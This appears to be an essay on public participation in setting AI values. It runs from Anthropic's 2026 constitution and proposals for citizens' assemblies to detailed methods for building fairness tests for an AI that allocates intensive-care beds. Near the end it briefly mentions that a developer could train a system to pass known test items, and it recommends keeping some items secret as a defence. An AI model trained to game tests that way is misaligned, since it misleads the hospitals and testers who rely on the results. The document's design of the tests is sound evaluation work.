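Anthropic did not repeat its 2023 experiment when it wrote the constitution published in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) credits five named authors, "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks colleagues and external reviewers. It calls itself the "final authority" on Anthropic's vision for Claude and says Anthropic expects to revise it. As Landemore points out, the millions of people who talk to Claude had no part in writing it.

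Askell and colleagues mostly prefer cultivating good judgment in Claude to giving it strict rules. Their main reasons are that Claude is capable enough for Anthropic to trust it as people trust an experienced professional, and that training on a narrow rule can have broad side effects. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might come to see itself as something that cares more about protecting itself than about helping.

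These reasons support a certain kind of document but do not settle who should write it. Members of the public could also describe good judgment and explain their reasons. The 2023 method would have been poorly suited to this, because separate statements voted on one at a time do not form a long explanation. An assembly, however, could comment on a draft.

Askell and colleagues also say that rules are better when mistakes are so serious that people need to be able to predict and evaluate what the model does. Choosing who gets an intensive-care bed is a good example. A hospital could therefore accept Anthropic's general approach and still want a fixed list of irrelevant features. It could also avoid the side effects of training the model on the list by using it only for testing.

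In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri thinks the main problem is who has the authority to decide. Abiri credits Anthropic with serious thought and openness, but argues that publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to the people it affects. Abiri adds that such a thorough document can make open questions look settled, and that Anthropic ignored its own evidence that the public would write something different and in some respects better.

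The point about accountability is sound. The claim that public input gave better results is much weaker, since the lower bias scores in the 2023 experiment may have had other causes. Landemore's version of this claim has the same weakness. It is also unclear that a long document discourages debate, since critics can argue with a company's reasons more easily when it has published them. But Abiri's case doesn't depend on either claim, because if people are entitled to a say, they have that right even when the company's own draft is just as good.

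Abiri also stresses how little the constitution covers. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Abiri's example is military use. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri notes that the limits it was defending came from its contract, not the constitution. A model built for hospital triage could also count as specialised, so even a constitution written by the public might not apply to it.

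### Proposals for independent bodies

Several proposals would reduce or end the companies' control of the process, but they differ greatly in how much authority they would give the public.

In August 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed a global process. Companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft within months. Fewer people would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global citizens' assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, which could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

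Landemore compares the authority of the result to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could invoke it, and a company or country that flouted it would damage its reputation. Those that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or preferential supplies of chips.

The early stages would depend heavily on the companies whose conduct the document is meant to guide. Landemore accepts that the companies' models have skewed values and that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. That is a good reason to improve an imperfect document over time, but a weaker reason for the people left out of the first draft to accept it in the meantime.

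The following month, Landemore joined Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, in proposing an assembly with a narrower task. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that AI companies and governments would slow down if each could be confident that the others would too. Evaluators whom the companies engage to apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot provide that confidence. Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. They say the solution is assurance, not coercion, so the assembly's authority would depend on rivals believing what it told them.

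Tang also discussed assemblies in an October interview with Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*. Frazier writes in the introduction that one reason to look beyond polls is that they indicate only broadly how the public would judge particular proposals for regulating AI.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation a central part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. In 2026 the campaign sent recommendations to the organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and began designing a toolkit for local assemblies. The deliberation would be advisory. One option in *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), by Connected by Data, now the campaign's interim secretariat, was for regional panels to contribute to scientific reports and summits.

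A global body would also have difficulty producing a list of features. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, warns that global exercises often produce recommendations too broad to implement. The declaration from the 2022 global assembly on climate included seven one-sentence statements, one of which affirmed the Paris Agreement. A global assembly on AI might well agree that hospitals should treat patients fairly, but a tester could not use that to decide whether age belongs on the list.

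Others want the public to have more direct power. One Project's *How to Make AI* calls for assemblies that can set binding goals and limits. Democracy Without Borders describes an idea from Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to put a citizens' assembly on OpenAI's board, alongside or instead of the appointed members. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions from a pool. The council would not draft any itself, so it would have a real choice, but only among the options others had provided.

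### What would bind a developer

None of these bodies could make the developer of a triage system follow a panel's list simply by publishing it. The developer could promise in advance to adopt the list, which would be better than deciding afterwards, but a company can usually withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

A contract would be stronger, and a hospital is well placed to insist on one. The hospital, or the health authority that funds it, could convene the panel before choosing a supplier and make the list part of the terms of purchase. The contract could require the developer to open the system to independent testers, and require the system to pass their tests before the hospital uses it and again after each major update. If the system failed, the hospital could withhold payment or stop using it.

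A law would apply to every hospital and developer in a country. Legislators could write the list into a statute or give a regulator the power to adopt it, provided they have authority over the subject. Germany's federal parliament lacked that authority, and its rules on intensive care were struck down for that reason.

Either route also largely answers Lafont's objection. The panel would recommend the list, but a public body accountable to voters would adopt it, so nobody would have to defer to the panel alone. That body should be free to reject an entry that breaks the law, contradicts another entry or cannot be tested. It should have to publish its reasons by a fixed date, and the developer should not decide whether they are good enough.

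Someone also has to check later that everyone has kept to the arrangement. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to setting values beforehand and reviewing afterwards whether institutions respected them, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical faults. For the hospital, specialists would run the tests, and a new panel could meet every few years to examine the results, hear from patients and reconsider disputed entries.

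Binding the developer of a general chatbot would be harder. No single customer has a hospital's bargaining power, and the users live under many governments. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists jurisdictional arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences between countries' rules, among the main obstacles to steering AI. A country could still require any chatbot sold there to pass its test, but if the country were small, the developer might leave the market instead.

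## Turning a panel's recommendation into a working test

A hospital can hold a developer to a panel's recommendation only if testers can tell when a system has violated it. Testers need test items, each a pair of case files, but panels usually write their recommendations as sentences. The choices made in turning those sentences into items can determine which systems pass.

### What "be unbiased" leaves open

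Suppose a panel recommends that the AI system allocating the last intensive-care bed should "be unbiased". The recommendation doesn't specify which patient characteristics the system should ignore, so whoever writes the test decides what the panel meant. One tester might vary only the patients' ethnicity and sex, while another also varies whether they have children. A system that favours parents would pass the first test and fail the second, and both testers could say they were following the panel.

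A tester who knows which features the panel had in mind may still not know how the system should treat them. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that fairness sometimes means treating groups the same and sometimes recognising legitimate differences between them, for example to correct a historical disparity. Giving extra priority to patients from ethnic minorities is biased if fairness means treating groups the same, but may be fair if it means recognising such differences.

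*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how far readings of a general rule can diverge. The study adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five open models whether chatbot responses complied with each one. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others about more than half of the responses. On a rule about equality and protection against discrimination, this happened for over 85 percent of responses. Some of this disagreement probably had little to do with the meaning of equality. The responses came from ordinary conversations, and it is unclear whether a reply about cooking breaks a rule that requires replies to "clearly recognize" a right to equality.

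He and colleagues also had a model rewrite some rules until twelve ways of reading them gave nearly the same answers. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, and the new version required them not to "promote or condone" either. Disagreement fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale where 0 means that every reading gives the same answer. Most of the people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet a response that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one. Similarly, a tester who changed "be unbiased" to "ignore ethnicity and sex" could get very consistent results, but for a narrower rule than the panel intended.

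Asking a model what the panel meant would hide the choice between possible readings of its recommendation. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this risk in court cases that depend on the meaning of a disputed word. The model's answer can present one view of what the word should cover as a fact about ordinary usage and leave out the readings the parties are arguing over.

General rules can still be useful for training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave a model little more than the principle of doing what is "good for humanity". The model detected harmful responses better than one trained on human ratings, although more specific principles allowed finer control. But it took the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, and nobody could easily see what that meaning was. This may be acceptable to a developer, but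 it is a problem for testing because a tester has to say in advance which verdicts count as failures.

### Varying age while holding the chance of survival fixed

Panels have often accepted age as evidence of a patient's prospects but refused to count it for its own sake. If a panel recommends that age count only as evidence of a patient's chance of survival, the test has to vary age while holding that chance fixed. The files in each pair below match in every other respect.

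| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Valid pair | Patient A is 45 and has a 62% chance of survival. Patient B is 70 and has a 60% chance. | Patient A is 70 and has a 62% chance of survival. Patient B is 45 and has a 60% chance. |
| Invalid pair | Patient A is 45 and patient B is 70. Neither file gives a chance of survival. | Patient A is 70 and patient B is 45. Neither file gives a chance of survival. |

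If the ranking changes in the valid pair, the system has used age in a way the panel ruled out. A change in the invalid pair doesn't show a violation, because the system may have used age to estimate survival, which the panel allowed. Aljohani and colleagues similarly instructed triage models to consider social facts only if these directly changed a clinical urgency stated in the file.

The gap of 2 percentage points avoids a tie, which a system might break at random. A much larger gap would make the test too easy. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, presented four models with two patients competing for treatment, one with an 85 percent chance of success and the other with a lower chance. They then added a sentence about the patients' circumstances, such as which one was a caregiver, and asked again. The added sentence affected the models' answers most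 when the chances were 85 and 82.5 percent. It made no meaningful difference when the second patient's chance was only 60 percent.

Each patient also has to be the younger one in one half of the pair. In Gibson and colleagues' main experiment, the older patient always had the lower chance. The models tended to move towards the younger patient, who was already ahead, so the ranking hardly ever changed. A tester who counted only changed rankings would have missed the preference for younger patients.

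In their set-up, both patients stood to gain about 20 years of healthy life if treatment worked, whatever their ages, which would be wrong for this panel. The panel allowed only the chance of survival to count, so a system that ranks the 45-year-old higher for having more years left should fail. If both files state the same gain, that system won't change its ranking and will pass. Stating equal gains makes sense for a panel that allows years of life to count.

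The way a test is presented can affect the result more than the patient feature being tested. Adding that the weaker patient was a caregiver raised the share of runs in which GPT-5-mini recommended that patient by 81 percentage points when the prompt included the model's first answer, but by 2.5 points when it did not. A hospital should therefore test the system as staff will use it, including any updates to a ranking after a nurse adds a note. The recommendations of GPT-5.4 and two newer Claude models did not change in small checks on caregiving and low income, so these figures are more useful for designing tests than for predicting how current systems behave.

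Some cases have no valid pair. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded 22 of its 9,368 cases from the gender comparison because the patient's condition was linked to sex. A file that mentions a patient's adult grandchildren would cause the same problem for a test of age.

Hiding age from the system may be simpler, but the system then couldn't use age to estimate survival when the file gives no estimate, which this panel had allowed. In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing the patient's name, gender and age did cut the share of changed verdicts from 11.7 to 0.5 percent for Gemini-3-Flash, about the same as when the researchers repeated an identical question.

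### Whether a ban on income covers postcodes

Suppose the panel also says the system must ignore a patient's income. A tester swaps the two patients' postcodes, and the ranking changes. Whether the system has broken the rule depends on what the panel thinks about postcodes, and it may never have discussed them.

Testers often answer this question without noticing. Aljohani and colleagues tested for sensitivity to socioeconomic status by describing a patient's neighbourhood as high-income or low-income, which treats the neighbourhood as equivalent to the patient's own circumstances. They also listed neighbourhood deprivation separately as a feature to ignore. Both choices are reasonable for triage, but they were the researchers' own judgments, and someone else might have allowed deprivation as evidence about a patient's health.

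A model that had to interpret the rule "ignore income" might well extend it to postcodes. In a study by He and colleagues, all five models leaned towards broad readings of rules overall, though the direction varied from rule to rule. A broad reading of this rule could also cover insurance, occupation and housing. A narrow reading would cover only an income stated in the file, so a system could still favour rich patients by using their addresses.

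Proxies can do serious harm even when everyone accepts the stated aim. Aljohani and colleagues cite a widely used American algorithm that was meant to identify patients who needed extra care. It used past healthcare costs as a measure of illness. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it gave them lower risk scores than white patients who were no sicker.

The panel therefore needs two questions about postcodes:

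- If the file states the chance of survival, may the postcode make any difference?
- If it doesn't, may the system use the postcode to estimate that chance?

Most people would probably say that a patient's postcode shouldn't count when the file already states the chance of survival, since the postcode then adds nothing about survival. Files that don't state it are harder, because a postcode might improve the estimate and still put poorer patients at a disadvantage. A panel that rejects the use of postcodes in both cases has banned them altogether. If it rejects only the first use, the tester should swap postcodes only in files that state the chance of survival.

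The tester should also compare files with different postcodes, rather than a file with a postcode and one without. Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested 32 proxies, each in a positive and a negative form. Models tended to rate a case's severity differently when certain words appeared, whether the form was positive or negative. If only one file had a postcode, the tester could mistake that effect for bias against poor areas.

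### When majorities contradict one another

Suppose three panel members consider the second question. They agree that the postcode may count if and only if two things are true: postcodes predict survival, and anything that predicts survival may count. They vote as follows.

| Member | Postcode predicts survival | Whatever predicts survival may count | Postcode may count |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
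| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. The second thinks postcodes are informative but some predictors are unfair to use, while the third would allow any predictor but doubts that postcodes are predictive. Yet the panel as a whole accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, trace the *discursive dilemma* to legal scholars who had noticed the pattern in courts. Most judges may find that a contract existed, and most may find that the defendant did what such a contract forbids, while only one judge believes both and would hold the defendant liable.

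List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule cannot remove the problem. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent views, give all members equal weight, treat all statements alike, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers.

The three members above show why. If all members and all statements count equally, the result for each statement can depend only on how many people support it. Two members accept the first premise, two accept the second, and two accept that the postcode must not count, so the procedure must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting them means that the postcode may count although both premises are false, which contradicts what the members agreed at the start.

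A panel therefore has to give something up. In *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, Pettit asks whether people who have debated the premises should then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow, a choice that reverses the result of the test.

If the panel votes on the premises, a system is allowed to use the postcode. The tester leaves it off the list, and a system that uses it to estimate survival passes the test. But the second premise would also allow income or disability wherever they predict survival, so the panel could end up permitting features that most of its members would reject if asked about them by name.

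If the panel votes on the conclusion, the postcode goes on the list and the same system fails the test. The two members who rejected postcodes had different reasons, so the tester has no principle to apply to other proxies, such as the distance from a patient's home to the hospital.

Voting on the conclusion is the better default for a test, because members then decide directly what will make a system fail. They should still record their views on the premises, since one premise is factual and the hospital can check it against patient records. If postcodes do predict survival, the third member should accept that postcodes may count, and the panel would allow them by two votes to one. If they don't, all three members should reject their use. Either finding would remove the contradiction, but evidence would not help if both premises were moral judgments.

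Requiring more than a simple majority can also prevent contradictions. List and Pettit report that a panel's results on k connected statements will be consistent if each statement needs the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members. For three statements, that is more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of members then dissent from each accepted statement, so at least one member, whose own views are consistent, must accept them all. A threshold of 85 percent, roughly the cut-off Anthropic applied to each opinion group, is high enough for six connected statements. But some questions then get no answer. In the example, no answer has more than two-thirds support, so the panel would decide nothing.

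### Scoring the features people disagree about

Suppose a larger panel has voted on three features, and a tester has measured how often two systems change their verdicts when each feature changes.

| Feature | Members who call it irrelevant | System X changes its verdict | System Y changes its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 95% | 6% | 12% |
| Age, with the chance of survival stated | 70% | 20% | 10% |
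| Parenthood | 50% | 40% | 10% |

System X is better at ignoring income, and system Y is better at ignoring the other two. How the tester handles disagreement determines which system has the lower overall failure rate.

| Scoring method | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average over features that at least 85% call irrelevant | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Average over features that more than half call irrelevant | 13.0% | 11.0% |
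| Weight each feature by the share who call it irrelevant | 18.5% | 10.9% |
| Weight each feature by that share minus the share who disagree | 10.3% | 11.4% |

A threshold gives a clear result that a hospital can put in a contract, but moving it from 85 percent to a simple majority changes which system wins. A threshold also treats a feature that narrowly misses it as if nobody had objected.

Graded weights avoid that sudden jump. The third method gives parenthood a weight of one half, so a system loses marks for responding to it but not for ignoring it, even though half of the panel thinks that ignoring it is the mistake. The fourth method allows for this by giving an evenly split feature no weight, which puts system X ahead again. Both formulas are easy to defend, and few panel members would realise that choosing between them could decide which system the hospital buys.

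A better solution is to put disputed features in a separate "no agreement" class, much as Beltoft and colleagues would mark some rules in a constitution as contested. With a cut-off of 85 percent, the tester would report failure rates of 6 and 12 percent on income, and publish the results for age and parenthood without counting them as failures. The cut-off is still somewhat arbitrary, but readers can see the results for features that fall short of it.

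The system will still rank parents somehow, so the public body that adopts the list should set a policy on each disputed feature. The tester can then check whether the system follows that policy. Until the body sets one, the tester can at least check that the system treats parents consistently across cases.

The tester should report both how far the system's preferences moved and how often its verdict changed, whichever class a feature is in. Of the models Gibson and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash shifted furthest towards caregivers on average, but its recommendation switched to the weaker patient in only 19 percent of runs. It had often started further from the point where its recommendation would switch, and in closer cases the same shift could have changed who got treated.

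### Asking about cases and returning the items to the panel

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* compares guiding a model by general principles and by decided cases to the way judges use statutes and precedents. Principles are open to interpretation, while cases are specific but alike and unlike in endless ways, so a list of decisions alone does not show which similarities matter. The article proposes combining the two. Participants on a platform like the one Anthropic used would choose a principle, a model would generate cases that apply it, and participants would decide whether each application matched what they meant.

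Some of those cases would go to people who had chosen different principles. When they give the same answer, they have reached what Sunstein calls an *incompletely theorized agreement*, in which people agree on an outcome but not on the reasons for it. One panel member may want to ignore income because all lives have equal worth, and another because rich patients already get better care. For an invariance test, they only have to agree that swapping the patients' incomes should not change the answer.

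The article objects to letting experts choose which facts vary between cases, as the Case Law team did, because this excludes considerations that the experts overlooked. It proposes letting a model vary the cases freely instead. That could work for training, but a test would be better if the public suggested which facts to vary and testers built the pairs of cases.

For the hospital bed, the whole process might run as follows:

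1. The public suggests features, and specialists establish which of them predict survival.
2. The panel votes on principles and separately on paired cases. For each pair, members say whether the verdict should stay the same, and why.
3. Testers look for conflicts between the two sets of votes and take them back to the panel.
4. Testers draft the items, and the panel approves, amends or rejects them.
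5. A new panel repeats the process every few years.

Voting on both principles and cases guards against the weaknesses of each. A member who says that age should never count might still favour a 20-year-old over a 90-year-old in a particular case. That member may want to add an exception to the principle, or may decide that the choice reflected prejudice. Only the member can say which, so the tester shouldn't resolve the conflict by averaging the answers.

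The reasons in step 2 would help with later questions of interpretation. He and colleagues note that courts can consult records of the debates that produced a law, while the constitutions used to train AI models have no equivalent. If the record shows that members rejected postcodes because they disadvantage poor patients, a tester has some basis for a provisional decision about housing, which the next panel can review.

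Their method could also find ambiguities in a draft rule before the panel votes. Testers could ask several models whether particular pairs would break the rule, then bring the pairs on which the models disagree to the panel to decide.

A panel can approve the test items without reading them all. If 5 percent of the items misrepresented the panel's view, a random sample of 59 would miss all of them only about 5 percent of the time (0.95^59). A panel that finds no mistakes in 59 randomly chosen items can therefore be fairly confident that less than 5 percent of the full set is wrong, provided its members would recognise a mistake. Six small groups could check about ten items each. The Collective Dialogues team already asked a new sample of the public to vote on each finished clause, so this kind of check is practical, although a clause is easier to judge than a pair of medical files.

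Testing every combination of features would quickly create more cases than any panel could review. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) created 12 versions of each emergency patient by combining two sexes with six racial categories, because bias can be stronger for particular combinations. Ten features with two values each would produce 1,024 versions of every case, so the panel should say which combinations concern it most.

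The final test should include some pairs of patients whose only difference everyone would agree is irrelevant. Gibson and colleagues told models that one patient had an odd case number and the other an even one, and found no systematic effect. If a hospital's system responds to case numbers, the tester should suspect a fault in the test procedure before blaming any particular feature. The hospital should also keep some approved items secret, since a developer could otherwise train the system to pass them.

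The next panel should meet early if the hospital adds a new kind of information to patients' files, because that could introduce a proxy that no panel has considered. Each new panel should vote on some of the same pairs as the last one, and testers should keep the old test items. If a system passes one year and fails the next, testers can rerun the old test to find out whether the system or the list has changed.
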